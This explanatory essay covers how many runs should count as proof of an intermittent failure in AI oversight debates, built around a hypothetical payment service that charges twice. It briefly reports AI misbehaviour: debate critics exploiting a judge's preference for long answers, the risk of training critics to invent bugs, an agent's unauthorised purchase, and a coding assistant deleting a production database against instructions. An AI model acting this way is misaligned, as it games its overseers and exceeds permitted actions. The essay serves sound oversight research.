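# How many runs should prove a rare failure? Standards of evidence for intermittent bugs in AI oversight debates

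## Oversight debates and failures that do not always appear

An oversight debate is a way to check AI work that the supervisor could not check alone. Two AI systems argue over an answer or a piece of work, and a judge, either a person or a less capable model, decides which is right. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed the procedure as a way to train AI systems on tasks too complicated for a human to judge directly. Researchers have since tried it on reading comprehension, mathematics and programming.

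In a debate about code, the judge can run the program and watch what happens, which isn't an option in most other subjects. That works well when a fault appears every time. But some faults appear in one run out of a hundred or a thousand, and the judge then has to decide how many runs to demand before believing either the debater who alleges the fault or the one who denies it. Research on debate has barely addressed this question. Most of the relevant work comes from statistics and from software engineers who deal with unreliable tests.

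### Why a weaker judge needs help

People can train an AI system by approving good behaviour as long as they can recognise it. Irving and colleagues give the example of a robot doing a backflip, where a person may be unable to produce the movement but can still see whether it succeeded. A long program is harder to judge because it can look fine yet contain a flaw too subtle for the reader to find. A second AI system could point out the flaw, but its report might be wrong, so the first system gets to answer. The exchange continues until the remaining disagreement is small enough for the judge to settle.

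In an example from Irving and colleagues, one debater recommends a holiday in Alaska and the other recommends Bali. The first says the judge's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and the second replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The judge follows this single line of argument instead of surveying everything one could say about the two places, and each debater has an incentive to choose their strongest points. Whether this leads to the truth depends on the proposal's central claim, that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". Irving and colleagues treat this as an empirical question to test in each setting.

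The most convenient version of debate for disputes about code has unequal roles. The *proposer* offers a piece of work and defends it. The *critic* examines the work and may allege a failure. The *judge* gives the verdict but can make only a limited number of checks. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) used this format on competitive-programming problems and logic puzzles in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind used a similar game to train a model on mathematics problems in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*. The judge voted eight times on each solution, the proposer's reward was the share of votes in its favour, and the critic received the rest.

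Results for debate so far are mixed. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports that debate raised human judges' accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%. Among AI judges, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, a drop that could be chance. Kenton and colleagues got a peak accuracy of 74.7% from debate training, compared with 72.6% when the same judge scored solutions without hearing a critic, and the judge stayed reliable for much longer. But they had to cap the critic's word count, because in early trials without a cap the critic won on almost every problem by writing long answers, which the judge favoured.

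### Why a failing test is attractive evidence

A judge that can be swayed by length needs evidence that does not depend on how well anyone argues. Transcripts published by Elasky and colleagues show how badly a debate can go without it. In one, the proposer's program was correct, but the critic traced it by hand, missed a step that updates a counter, and claimed that the program printed −1 instead of the correct answer, 3. When the proposer pointed out the missing step, the critic repeated the same faulty trace. They remark that such a trace looks plausible to a judge "that is not actually running the program". Across their three pairs of models on code, 3.0% to 10.7% of the critics' decisions were objections to correct programs.

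The opposite happened in another debate, where the critic correctly said that the proposer's program gave the wrong answer for the input zero. The judge, a small model called gpt-oss-20B, made a table that listed a special case for zero that the code did not contain, and dismissed the critic with a stated confidence of 0.99. In either debate, running the program once would have exposed the mistake without requiring the judge to understand the code.

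Proponents of debate have had this kind of evidence in mind for some time. Bowman (2023), in *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness*, a talk on debate research at New York University and the AI company Anthropic, lists code that the human can run and check as something a debater might offer to support a claim. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, a set of slides by Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras from the 2024 International Conference on Machine Learning, gives a worked example. One debater claims it can reverse the hash function Bitcoin relies on, which is designed so that nobody can work out the input from the output. Its method uses a made-up operation called "centriphylation". The opponent objects that centriphylation fails 5% of the time and that the algorithm would need it thousands of times, so the algorithm has almost no chance of working. The first debater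 insists that centriphylation works 100% of the time. The opponent then attaches a file of test inputs and predicts that the algorithm will either fail on at least one of them or not finish within an hour. The first debater hands over the code, the judge finds that it doesn't work, and the opponent wins.

The judge in that example never needs to measure the 5% failure rate. If each use of the operation fails 5% of the time, the probability that a thousand uses in a row all succeed is 0.95^1000, or roughly 5 in 10^23, so a single run of the whole algorithm is almost certain to fail. One counterexample is also enough to refute the disputed claim, because it is a claim about what happens "100% of the time". Most complaints about unreliable software involve neither a near-certain failure in a single run nor a claim that one counterexample would refute.

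### A payment service that sometimes charges twice

In a hypothetical debate, the proposer has written a payment service for an online shop. The service requests payment from the bank and repeats the request if no answer comes within a few seconds. The critic alleges that the first request sometimes goes through anyway, so the customer pays twice. It supplies a test that places one order with a dummy card, passing if there is one charge and failing if there are two. The judge cannot follow the argument about retries and timing, but it can run the test. It runs the test five times, and the test passes each time.

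The proposer now says the allegation is refuted, and the critic replies that it only said the failure happens "sometimes". What the judge saw is consistent with both statements.

The judge needs a few definitions to see how little evidence the five passes provide. A *run* is one execution of the disputed work under stated conditions (here the same code, order and dummy bank), recorded as pass or fail. The *failure rate*, p, is the probability that a single run fails under those conditions. An *intermittent failure* appears in some runs but not others under the same stated conditions. Suppose that the shop can tolerate a double charge in 1 order out of 1,000 (the *tolerable rate*, p0), and that the critic commits to showing a rate of at least 1 in 100 (the *alleged rate*, p1). These figures only illustrate the arithmetic.

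Allowing five runs resembles what engineers do. *On the Flakiness of LLM-Generated Tests* (Berndt, Bach and colleagues, 2026) describes an industrial project at Meta in which engineers ran each AI-generated test five times to filter out inconsistent ones before developers saw them. Developers usually do fewer reruns on GitHub's automated build service. *Understanding and Detecting Flaky Builds in GitHub Actions* (2026) reports that developers reran 155,488 builds, 91.6% of them exactly once. Yet of the 35,634 builds with inconsistent outcomes in that data, 10,406 needed between 2 and 20 reruns before the outcome changed.

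Engineers call a test *flaky* if it both passes and fails on the same code. *Taming Timeout Flakiness* (2024) reports that most flaky tests in SAP HANA, a large commercial database system, fail in 1% to 20% of runs. Failures can be much rarer in other software. For *A Large-Scale Dynamic Characterization of Flaky Tests in Quantum Software* (2025), Kim, Khoramrokh and colleagues ran the test suite of Qiskit Terra, a library for programming quantum computers, 10,000 times for each of 23 releases. They found 62 flaky tests with a median failure rate of 9 in 10,000. They also cite an earlier study of ordinary software in which ten reruns exposed only about 26% of the flaky tests.

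If each run fails with probability p regardless of the others, five passes in a row have probability (1 − p)^5. At the rates just mentioned that comes to:

| Failure rate per run | Chance of five passes | Where the rate comes from |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 5 | 32.8% | upper end for most flaky SAP HANA tests |
| 1 in 100 | 95.1% | lower end for most flaky SAP HANA tests; the critic's alleged rate |
| 1 in 1,000 | 99.5% | the shop's tolerable rate |
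| 9 in 10,000 | 99.6% | median flaky test in Qiskit Terra |

The judge is trying to tell the second row from the third, but five passes are almost equally likely under both. A judge who began at even odds between "fails 1 time in 100", the critic's figure, and "fails 1 time in 1,000" should lower its probability for the critic's figure from 50% to 48.9%. Five passes do count against a service that fails very often, but even a service that double-charged on 45% of orders would pass five times in a row about one time in twenty.

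### A run as the toss of a biased coin

The calculation treats each run as the toss of a coin that lands on "fail" with probability p. Nobody in the debate knows p for certain. After n runs with k failures, the probability of the judge's record is

C(n, k) · p^k · (1 − p)^(n − k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to arrange k failures among n runs. This is the binomial distribution. All the judge can do is compare how well different values of p account for the k failures it counted.

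Irving and colleagues observe that debating whether a coin came up heads is useless if the coin stays hidden. The payment service poses a milder version of this problem, because the judge can see as many runs as it is willing to pay for but cannot directly observe the probability of failure.

Berndt and colleagues use the standard formal definition, under which a test is flaky if n executions include at least one pass and at least one failure. By that definition, the payment test is not flaky after five runs but may become flaky at the three-hundredth, although the service has not changed. A label that depends on the number of runs is close to useless for a judge with a limited budget. *Do Test and Environmental Complexity Increase Flakiness?* (2024), another study of SAP HANA, uses the share of executions that fail instead of a yes-or-no label, because all tests are flaky to some degree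 in a large enough testing environment.

The model assumes that p stays the same from run to run and that the runs are independent, so that the outcome of one carries no information about the next. Kim and colleagues make the same assumption when they work out rerun budgets, and they executed every run in a clean, isolated environment. The assumption could easily be false for the payment service. If the dummy bank is slow only in the evening, five runs on the same morning provide little more evidence than one. A failed run also does not necessarily mean that the service is faulty. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026) points out that developers of AI agents may be unable to tell whether a failure comes from a genuine defect, the randomness of the model's output or the environment.

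### Two ways to be wrong

The judge can make two mistakes about the critic's allegation. *False credit* is accepting the allegation when the failure rate is tolerable; its probability is alpha. *False dismissal* is rejecting the allegation when the failure rate is at least the alleged rate; its probability is beta. If the failure rate is between the tolerable and alleged rates, say 1 in 300, neither verdict counts as an error. This gap is deliberate, because distinguishing a rate of 1 in 1,000 from one slightly above it would take an impractical number of runs.

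Suppose the judge's rule was to credit the critic if any of the five runs failed. At the tolerable failure rate, the rule would wrongly credit the critic only 0.5% of the time, so it protects the proposer well. But at the alleged rate, it would wrongly dismiss the critic's complaint 95.1% of the time.

Which mistake does more harm depends on what the verdict is for. Elasky and colleagues argue that in training it is worse to endorse a wrong answer (their "false positive", here a false dismissal) than to reject a right one, because endorsing flawed work teaches a model that it is acceptable, while rejecting good work only withholds a reward. That is persuasive for the proposer's training. But where the critic gains whatever the proposer loses, as in the game that Kenton and colleagues used, every false credit also rewards a critic for an unfounded allegation, so a judge who ignored alpha would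 train critics to invent bugs.

### How strong the evidence must be, and who loses without it

In a debate over an intermittent failure, it helps to split the "burden of proof" into two parts. The *standard of proof* is how strong the evidence must be before the judge accepts an allegation. The *default verdict* is the verdict the judge gives when the evidence meets neither side's standard.

Two judges could agree on what the evidence shows and still decide the payment case in opposite ways. Both conclude, correctly, that after five passes the critic has not shown a failure rate of 1 in 100 and the proposer has not shown a rate below 1 in 1,000. One judge holds, as criminal courts do, that an unproven allegation fails, so the service goes live. The other holds, as drug regulators do, that an unproven payment service should not be released to customers, so it stays off. Arguing further about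 the five passes would not settle their disagreement, because they already agree on what those passes show.

Some debate researchers avoid a default verdict by letting the judge stay undecided. In Bowman's version, the judge should answer 50-50 unless a debater has made a complete case, even if one argued much better than the other. He accepts that many debates will then end unresolved, as long as the resolved ones come out right. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023) likewise asked judges for probabilities, so that they could express low confidence after a confusing or undecidable debate. Irving and colleagues would reward a debater for admitting ignorance only if the debater successfully argues that the ignorance is justified, since otherwise a debater could win every debate by claiming that nobody can know. An even split is fine in training, but the shop has to switch the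 service on or leave it off, so if the judge reports 50-50, whoever reads the report must choose the default verdict.

### What the protocol has to fix

A standard of proof such as "convincing evidence of an intermittent failure" is too vague to apply to a series of passes and failures. The protocol has to specify a failure rate, a number of runs and a stopping rule before any runs are counted.

If the critic claims that a program "sometimes" fails but gives no rate, the claim is true even of a service that double-charges one customer in ten million, and no number of passing runs could refute it. The number of runs determines how often the judge will make each of the two errors and how much computation the test takes. Theorists have begun to measure how much work a debate requires of the judge. *Debate is efficient with your time* (2026) measures this work as the number of bits that the judge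 must read from the transcript. Running a disputed program repeatedly is separate work, and for a rare failure it may well be the larger part.

The stopping rule is the easiest of these to forget. A critic who may keep running the test until it fails will eventually win against any service whose failure rate is above zero. Even if the service fails at exactly the tolerable rate, the critic has a 63% chance of finding a failure within the first thousand runs. A judge who stops after five runs because five passes look convincing makes the same mistake in the proposer's favour.

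## What the critic claims, and what failure rate should count

In the payment debate, the critic said that the service "sometimes" charges a customer twice. It could have meant any of these claims:

- A double charge can happen (p > 0).
- Double charges happen too often (p > p0, so more than 1 order in 1,000 for this shop).
- Double charges happen at about a particular rate, such as 1 order in 100.

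People call all of these "a bug", but different evidence would refute each one, so the judge needs to identify which one the critic is defending before it runs anything.

### What would refute each claim

One genuine double charge proves that a double charge can happen. Passing runs can't refute that claim, so a proposer who denies it has to argue from the design of the service. It might say that both payment requests carry the same order number and that the bank refuses to charge the same number twice. If so, a double charge is impossible however slowly the bank answers. The refusal is supposed to work every time, so the judge can check that part of the argument in a single run by sending the bank the same order number twice.

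One double charge doesn't prove that double charges happen too often, since a service that fails at exactly the tolerable rate also fails now and then. To refute the claim that they do, the proposer needs enough runs with few enough failures to put an upper limit on p that is below p0. DNV's *Why rare failures matter for the assurance of embodied AI*, an article from a company that certifies ships and industrial systems, draws the same distinction for drones and autonomous vessels. A sample with no failures can be misleading, because ordinary testing may miss the rare conditions in which failures occur. DNV prefers to state that the failure probability is below some figure, and to give the confidence level, such as 99.9%, and the assumptions behind it.

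One of those assumptions, that the tests resemble normal use, matters for the payment service. Suppose the critic's test makes the dummy bank slow on every order, while the real bank is slow on only 1 order in 50, and double charges happen only when the bank is slow. Then a failure in 1 of 20 test runs corresponds to a failure in 1 of 1,000 real orders, which the shop can tolerate. A judge who compared 1 in 20 directly with p0 would credit the critic for the wrong reason.

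The claim that double charges happen at "about 1 in 100" can be wrong in either direction. In 1,000 runs, zero failures would count against it, but so would 60, which would be much worse for the shop. The critic shouldn't lose for understating the problem, so the protocol should treat the alleged rate as a minimum and commit the critic to showing p ≥ p1.

Now suppose the judge makes 1,000 runs under realistic conditions and 3 of them fail. If the failures are genuine, a double charge can happen. Whether double charges happen too often is less clear, because a service at exactly the tolerable rate would produce three or more failures about 8% of the time. The critic's figure of 1 in 100 looks wrong, because a service that bad would produce three or fewer failures only about 1% of the time. The critic can truthfully say that it found a bug, but the proposer is also right that the critic exaggerated.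 If the protocol only asks whether "there is a bug", the judge has no good way to choose between them.

### Why the two rates need a gap

The judge needs two failure rates because a single cutoff can't keep both alpha and beta low. With a single cutoff, the judge would credit the critic if p is above 1 in 1,000 and dismiss the allegation otherwise. But under any fixed testing rule, the chance of crediting the critic changes smoothly as p changes. If that chance is 5% when p is exactly 1 in 1,000, it is only slightly higher when p is just above that. So alpha is 5%, but beta is almost 95%. More runs narrow the range of failure rates where the judge is likely to wrongly dismiss the allegation, but they can't eliminate it.

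With a gap between p0 and p1, the judge can hold both error probabilities down at a finite cost. In n runs at the tolerable rate, the expected number of failures is n · p0, and the actual number typically varies around it by about √(n · p0). Raising the rate to p1 adds n · (p1 − p0) to the expected number. To keep alpha and beta at 5% each, this addition has to be about 3.3 times the typical variation. When the two rates are close, that gives

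n ≈ 11 · p0 / (p1 − p0)².

Halving the gap therefore roughly quadruples the number of runs. The formula is too crude for wide gaps, so the figures below come from calculating the error probabilities directly. All rows use a tolerable rate of 1 in 1,000, and the last column assumes each run takes ten seconds on one machine.

| Alleged rate | Runs | Failures needed to credit the critic | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
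| 10 in 1,000 (the critic's figure) | about 630 | 3 | under 2 hours |
| 5 in 1,000 | about 1,830 | 5 | about 5 hours |
| 2 in 1,000 | about 15,700 | 23 | almost 2 days |
| 1.1 in 1,000 | about 1.14 million | about 1,195 | over 4 months |

A sequential test, which checks the evidence after every run, can often stop sooner than this, but it still needs many runs to tell nearly equal rates apart.

The true failure rate may lie inside the gap, and the judge won't know if it does. Under the 630-run rule, the judge would credit the critic about 35% of the time if the service fails 1 run in 300, and about 61% of the time if it fails 1 in 200. The judge should give the verdict the rule produces and report the number of failures with it. It should not add runs until the result looks clearer, because that means changing the rule after seeing the evidence.

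Reporting the count also keeps readers from taking a verdict for the critic as confirmation of the alleged rate of 1 in 100. Three failures in 630 runs are enough to credit the critic, but the observed rate is 1 in 210, about half the alleged rate. The verdict means only that the rate is probably too high to tolerate.

The shop has to be able to accept either verdict for rates in the gap. If a failure rate of 1 in 300 would be a serious problem, the alleged rate is too high for the shop's purposes. Lowering it to 1 in 300 would raise the number of runs needed from 630 to about 3,950. This is a reason for the shop to help set p1 rather than leave it to the critic, who may prefer whichever rate is easiest to argue for.

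### Setting the tolerable rate from use and harm

A real protocol can work out the tolerable rate from how often people will use the service and how much harm each failure does. The starting point is

expected failures = failure rate × number of uses.

If the shop takes 10,000 orders a year, a rate of 1 in 1,000 would produce an average of 10 double charges a year. The actual number in any given year would vary by chance, usually between 4 and 17. The rate the critic alleges would produce an average of 100.

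To choose p0, the shop can work backwards from the number of double charges it could handle in a year. If it could handle about ten, each with a refund and an annoyed customer, it divides 10 by its 10,000 yearly orders and gets 1 in 1,000. At that rate, a marketplace running the same code on a million orders a year would get 1,000 double charges. To keep the number at ten, it would need a p0 of 1 in 100,000. A judge therefore can't decide what rate is acceptable by studying the code alone.

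Counting failures works well enough when each one does a similar, limited amount of harm, but the harm can vary widely. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) describe two incidents in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*. In one, OpenAI's Operator, an AI agent that uses a web browser, made an unauthorised $31.43 purchase after a newspaper columnist asked it to find cheap eggs. In the other, the software company Replit's coding assistant deleted an entire production database despite explicit instructions not to make such changes. Each incident would count as one failure in an ordinary success rate. Engineers in safety-critical industries instead assess the probability of a failure separately from its consequences. Rabanser and colleagues cite aviation's target of one catastrophic error per billion flight hours.

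Suppose the critic alleges something worse than a double charge: when the service repeats a payment request, it sometimes destroys the shop's order records beyond recovery. One such failure would put the shop out of business. The expected number of failures per year is then the wrong quantity, because the shop would not be around to absorb a second one. What matters is the probability of at least one failure in N uses:

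1 − (1 − p)^N, which is close to N · p when N · p is small.

At a rate of 1 in 1,000, the shop would almost certainly be ruined within its first 10,000 orders. If it will accept a 1 in 10,000 chance of ruin per year, p0 has to be about 1 in 100 million. The proposer can't demonstrate a rate that low by repeating the test. Doing so would take around 300 million runs without a failure, or about 95 years on one machine at ten seconds per run.

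The critic's claim is much easier to support. If the service fails only once in 100 million runs, the chance of seeing at least one failure in 630 runs is about 6 in a million. A single genuine failure is therefore strong evidence that the rate is intolerable. For ruinous failures, the protocol can skip the count and credit the critic for any confirmed occurrence, which gives the same answer as the threshold with less arithmetic.

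That rule requires a confirmed failure because the test program itself can be wrong. Even if it wrongly reported destroyed records only once in 100,000 runs, false reports would still be a thousand times more common than genuine failures at the tolerable rate. When the first failure appears, the judge should inspect the records from that run. Waiting for a second failure would waste runs and could mean rejecting proof of a fault that needs to happen only once.

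### How sure the judge should be

Once the rates are fixed, the judge still has to decide how strong the evidence must be. One way is to compare the harm done by the two possible mistakes. Let C_f be the harm from false credit and C_m the harm from false dismissal. Let q be the judge's probability, after seeing the runs, that the failure rate is intolerable. Neither verdict is an error for rates between p0 and p1, so the judge can leave those rates out and compare only p ≥ p1 with p ≤ p0.

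If the judge credits the critic, it makes a mistake with probability 1 − q, so the expected cost is (1 − q) · C_f. If it dismisses the allegation, the expected cost is q · C_m. Crediting is cheaper when

(1 − q) · C_f < q · C_m,

which rearranges to

q > C_f / (C_f + C_m).

If delaying a sound service would cost the shop $1,000 (C_f) and launching a faulty one would cost it $19,000 (C_m), the judge should credit the critic whenever q is above 1,000/20,000, or 5%. If the costs were equal, the threshold would be 50%. If they were reversed, it would be 95%, which is closer to how people usually think of criminal trials.

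This 5% cost threshold favours the critic, because the judge sides with it even when the service is probably fine, whereas an alpha of 5% protects the proposer by keeping false credit rare. Among allegations that only just pass the threshold, 19 out of 20 would be false. The shop would still break even on them, because 19 needless delays cost $19,000, the same as one faulty launch.

To calculate q, the judge needs the results of the runs and a *prior*, the probability it gave to the allegation before any runs. In the simple case where the failure rate is either 1 in 100 or 1 in 1,000, each failure multiplies the odds in favour of the critic's figure by 10, and each pass multiplies them by 0.99/0.999, or about 0.991. With the 5% threshold, a judge who starts at 50% would credit the critic before any runs, and it would take 326 passes in a row to change its verdict. If the judge started at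 1% instead, it would dismiss the allegation before any runs, but one failure in the first 73 runs would be just enough to change its verdict.

The obvious objection to this approach is that the proposer will argue for a low prior and say that delays are expensive, while the critic will argue for a high prior and say that double charges are expensive. In the example above, the judges who started at 50% and at 1% would give opposite verdicts after the same five passes. A weak judge would also have to settle arguments about business losses and base rates, which it can't check by running the program.

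The best reply is to fix the costs and the prior before the debate begins. The shop is the natural choice to set the costs, since it will bear them. It could base the prior on the share of similar past allegations that proved true. Either figure could be wrong, but fixing both in advance prevents the debaters from arguing for whichever figure helps them once they have seen the evidence. The judge can also report how much the runs changed the odds (five passes multiplied them by 0.956), so that a reader with different costs or a different prior can reach their own verdict.

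However, past allegations are a less reliable guide than they look. Habchi, Haben and colleagues (2021), in *A Qualitative Study on the Sources, Impacts, and Mitigation Strategies of Flaky Tests*, cite figures from Google in which 84% of changes from pass to fail involved a flaky test. A developer who sees a new failure there has good reason to suspect the test before the code. Yet when Habchi and colleagues interviewed 14 software practitioners, they learned that developers had wrongly dismissed some buggy or unpredictable features as flaky tests. If nobody investigates a dismissed failure, it is never recorded as a real fault, and the low prior appears correct. A team that takes its prior from past cases should therefore recheck a random sample of the allegations it dismissed.

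The harm from false credit should be weighed with the same care. Checking one false allegation may take little time, but an AI critic can produce hundreds, so the total can become large. Google's *From finding to fixing*, an announcement about automated security patches, notes that AI agents that scan code often produce reports with a high rate of false positives, which take up developers' time.

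### Rules that people already use

Organisations that have to judge intermittent failures mostly don't calculate a threshold like this. They use simpler rules, which differ in ways that make sense given what each stands to lose.

One example is ClusterFuzz, Google's system for running programs on large numbers of generated inputs to find ones that cause crashes. Google counts a crash as reliably reproducible if the same input consistently crashes the program in the same way. According to Google's *Fixing a bug*, ClusterFuzz doesn't treat inputs that fail this standard as important, but if the same kind of crash appears very frequently, it files a bug even though no single input reproduces the crash reliably. Chromium's *Reproducing Crashes from ClusterFuzz*, a guide for developers of the open-source browser behind Google Chrome, describes the same policy.

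The exception is sensible, because a fault that nobody can reproduce on demand may still happen too often. For example, 40 separate double charges in the payment shop's bank records for 10,000 orders would be strong evidence of an intolerable rate, even if the critic's test passed every time. The judge would have to conclude that the test had missed the conditions that cause the fault.

For a crash that is slightly unreliable, Chromium suggests running the input 100 times. This would catch a crash that occurs in 1 run out of 20 about 99.4% of the time. It would catch a crash at the critic's alleged rate only 63% of the time, and one at the shop's tolerable rate less than 10%. Another Chromium guide, *Reproducing ClusterFuzz bugs*, advises developers not to spend too long rerunning a crash that neither they nor ClusterFuzz can reproduce. If the report doesn't give them enough to work with,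 they can mark it "WontFix". Developers with a long queue of other crashes may reasonably accept some false dismissals to save time.

ClusterFuzz also has a rule for closing unreliable crashes that stop appearing. If someone has filed a bug, the system closes it after two weeks without a crash. If nobody has, it closes the case after one week. Two quiet weeks are stronger evidence of a fix when the crash used to appear often. If it appeared at random, once a day on average, the chance of two quiet weeks without a fix would be less than one in a million. At once a week, the chance would be about 14%. So the rule works best for frequent crashes, which are also the ones that ClusterFuzz will file without a reliable example.

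Pwn2Own, a hacking contest, is much more lenient toward the person making the claim. Contestants try to break into a device or program in front of the organisers. Under the Zero Day Initiative's rules for the October 2026 contest, a contestant has up to three attempts of ten minutes each, all within thirty minutes, and needs only one to succeed. If the attempts are independent, an attack that works half the time has an 87.5% chance of winning.

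That is a good rule for showing that something can happen, particularly when one successful attack could be ruinous. But it is a poor way to estimate how often the attack works. At its May 2026 contest, the Zero Day Initiative let contestants modify their attack after a failed attempt, so the three attempts might not test the same attack. The rule would be nearly useless for the payment service, because three attempts would have only about a 3% chance of exposing a double charge that happens in 1 run out of 100.

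The closest published rule to one for an oversight debate comes from the AI Cyber Challenge (AIxCC), a contest organised by DARPA, the US defence research agency, in which AI systems searched software for security flaws. For the final round, AIxCC's *Procedures & Scoring Guide V2* (2025) required each system to back an alleged flaw with an input that made the program crash. The input had to "reliably reproduce the crash" when the organisers ran it. If they couldn't confirm the crash, they rejected the submission, which lowered the system's score. A reproducible crash that came from the testing code rather than the program under test earned no points but didn't lower the system's accuracy score.

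AIxCC's penalty discourages AI systems from submitting large numbers of unfounded allegations, which is valuable when crediting a false one does serious harm. But in the payment debate, the same rule would penalise a critic who was right. Even if the service did charge 1 customer in 100 twice, an attempt to reproduce the fault would usually fail, so the critic would do better to say nothing.

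## Why showing a failure takes fewer runs than ruling one out

Google's *Testing for Reliability*, a chapter on testing large online services, points out that a failing test generally proves a system is unreliable, while passing tests don't necessarily prove it is reliable. The difference is greatest for the claim that the payment service *never* charges a customer twice. One confirmed double charge refutes that claim, but a million passing runs in a row wouldn't prove it, because a service that fails once in ten million runs would pass them all about 90% of the time.

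The shop only requires a failure rate of at most 1 in 1,000, so a finite number of passes can be good evidence that the service is acceptable. Passes are still weaker evidence than failures, but the judge can now calculate how much weaker.

### The chance of seeing at least one failure

Since n independent runs all pass with probability (1 − p)^n, the chance of at least one failure is

1 − (1 − p)^n.

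For this to be at least 95%, (1 − p)^n has to be 0.05 or less. Taking logarithms gives

n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p).

When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, and ln(0.05) is close to −3, so the judge needs about 3/p runs. A failure that is ten times rarer takes ten times as many runs to find.

| Failure rate | Chance of a failure in 50 runs | Chance of a failure in 1,000 runs | Runs for a 95% chance | Time at ten seconds per run |
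|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 39.5% | over 99.99% | 299 | 50 minutes |
| 1 in 1,000 | 4.9% | 63.2% | 2,995 | about 8 hours |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.5% | 9.5% | 29,956 (roughly 30,000) | about 3.5 days |

Kim and colleagues used this formula in their study of the quantum-computing library Qiskit Terra. Of the 62 flaky tests they found, 34 failed in at most 1 run out of 1,000, and 4 of those failed only once in 10,000 runs. Another 13 failed in more than a tenth of their runs. A developer who reran every test 50 times would almost certainly see those 13 fail, but would have less than a 5% chance of seeing any given one of the 34 fail. Even 10,000 runs, which took about 70 years of processor time across all the releases, would have about a 37% chance of missing a test with a failure rate of 1 in 10,000.

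Reproducing a rare failure can take far more runs than the critic needed to find it. Suppose a critic reports one failure in 10,000 runs. If the rate really is 1 in 10,000, the judge needs about 30,000 runs for a 95% chance of seeing the failure again. But a single failure leaves the rate very uncertain. Kim and colleagues calculate that the lower end of the 95% confidence interval is about 1.8 in 100,000, and at that rate the judge would need about 169,000 runs for the same chance. For the payment service, that would take almost three weeks on one machine. A judge that tried 10,000 runs, saw no failure and accused the critic of inventing it would often be wrong.

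### What a clean series of runs rules out

The same formula tells the judge what it can conclude from runs that all pass. It looks for the failure rate at which n passes in a row would have only a 5% chance:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

*Statistical design considerations for pilot studies* derives this bound for small medical trials in which no patient has the adverse event being studied. At any rate above the bound, the chance of seeing no events would be below 5%, so statisticians call it a 95% upper confidence bound.

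For large n, the bound is close to 3/n, a shortcut known as the *rule of three*. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommended it in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* to surgeons reporting series of operations without a death or complication. They give the rule for samples larger than 30. For the judge's five passes, the shortcut gives an upper bound of 60%, while the exact formula gives 45%.

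For the payment service, 300 clean runs put the upper bound on the failure rate at about 1 in 100, which is enough to reject the critic's figure. But the rate could still be several times the tolerable one, so these runs don't show that the service is acceptable. To bring the bound down to 1 in 1,000, the proposer needs 2,995 clean runs. That number depends only on the rate the proposer has to rule out, so a perfect service needs as many runs as a mediocre one that happens to pass.

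An acceptable service can easily fail this test. If it double-charged half as often as the shop tolerates, it would get through 2,995 runs without a failure only 22% of the time. At a tenth of the tolerable rate, it would pass 74% of the time. The protocol can allow for an occasional failure, but it would then need about 4,740 runs with one failure, or 6,300 with two, to reach the same upper bound. The number of failures allowed must be set in advance, or the proposer could keep asking for a longer series whenever a failure appears.

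The rule of three gives an upper bound on the failure rate, not an estimate of it. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems* (Winkler, Smith and Fryback, 2002) discusses a hypothetical new contrast agent, a substance that radiologists give patients before a scan. None of the first 167 patients has a serious reaction, so the upper bound is 1.8%. The old agent is known to cause a reaction in 0.15% of patients. It would be a mistake to conclude that the new agent is twelve times as dangerous, since the bound is high only because the sample is small.

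The rule also doesn't establish a 95% probability that the rate is below 3/n, because that would require a prior. With few observations, the choice of prior matters a great deal. Winkler and colleagues start with a prior based on the old agent's risk, with a 95% probability that the new agent's risk is below 0.75%. After the 167 clean cases, that 95% bound falls to 0.11%, compared with 1.8% from the rule of three. Supposedly neutral priors can also give very different results. After ten clean observations, the ones they compare give 95% bounds from almost zero to 23.8%.

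An upper bound that is cautious in one calculation can be reckless to use in another. Winkler and colleagues became interested in the problem when Smith's newborn daughter tested positive for a rare metabolic disorder, the first positive after about 13,000 correct negatives. The rule of three gives an upper bound of 3 in 13,000 for the test's false-positive rate. With that bound, the probability that she has the disorder is about 2%, but with their best estimate of 1 in 14,000, it is about 5%. Assuming more false alarms makes the illness look less likely. A judge that assumes the worst about the payment test's false alarms will make the same mistake and dismiss genuine double charges too readily.

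Finally, the bound covers only failures that the test can detect. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for researchers who combine medical studies, advises readers of a trial with no adverse events to check how thoroughly the investigators looked for them. If the payment test checks the customer's account before some of the second charges arrive, it will record those runs as passes. A test that detects only half of all double charges needs twice as many clean runs to support the same bound, so 3,000 clean runs would rule out only rates above about 1 in 500.

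### What a single failure is worth

Suppose one run fails. At the tolerable rate, the chance of any failure in 50 runs is only 4.9%, so a failure would be surprising. In 1,000 runs, the chance is 63%, so the judge should expect a failure.

A better measure is how far the whole record shifts the judge's odds between the two rates. A failure multiplies the odds in favour of the critic's figure by 10, and a pass by about 0.991, so exactly one failure in n runs multiplies them by

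10 × (0.99 / 0.999)^(n − 1).

One failure in 50 runs therefore favours the critic's figure by 6.4 to 1. With one failure in 255 runs, the evidence is nearly balanced, and with more runs it favours the tolerable rate. One failure in 1,000 runs favours the tolerable rate by more than 800 to 1.

So it takes about 254 passes to cancel one failure. When the dispute is about a threshold, a failure is much stronger evidence than a pass, but enough passes can outweigh it. A failing run is therefore little evidence about the rate unless the critic reveals how many runs it made. A critic that leaves out its passes could present evidence for the proposer as evidence against it.

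### Choosing the number of runs in advance

In the simplest protocol, the judge decides before starting how many runs to do and how many failures are needed to credit the critic, choosing numbers that keep the chances of false credit and false dismissal each at 5% or less. More runs give any service more chances to fail. For a given failure threshold, this makes false credit more likely when the service is acceptable and false dismissal less likely when it is bad.

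| Failures needed to credit the critic | Most runs that keep false credit at 5% or less | Fewest runs that keep false dismissal at 5% or less |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 51 | 299 |
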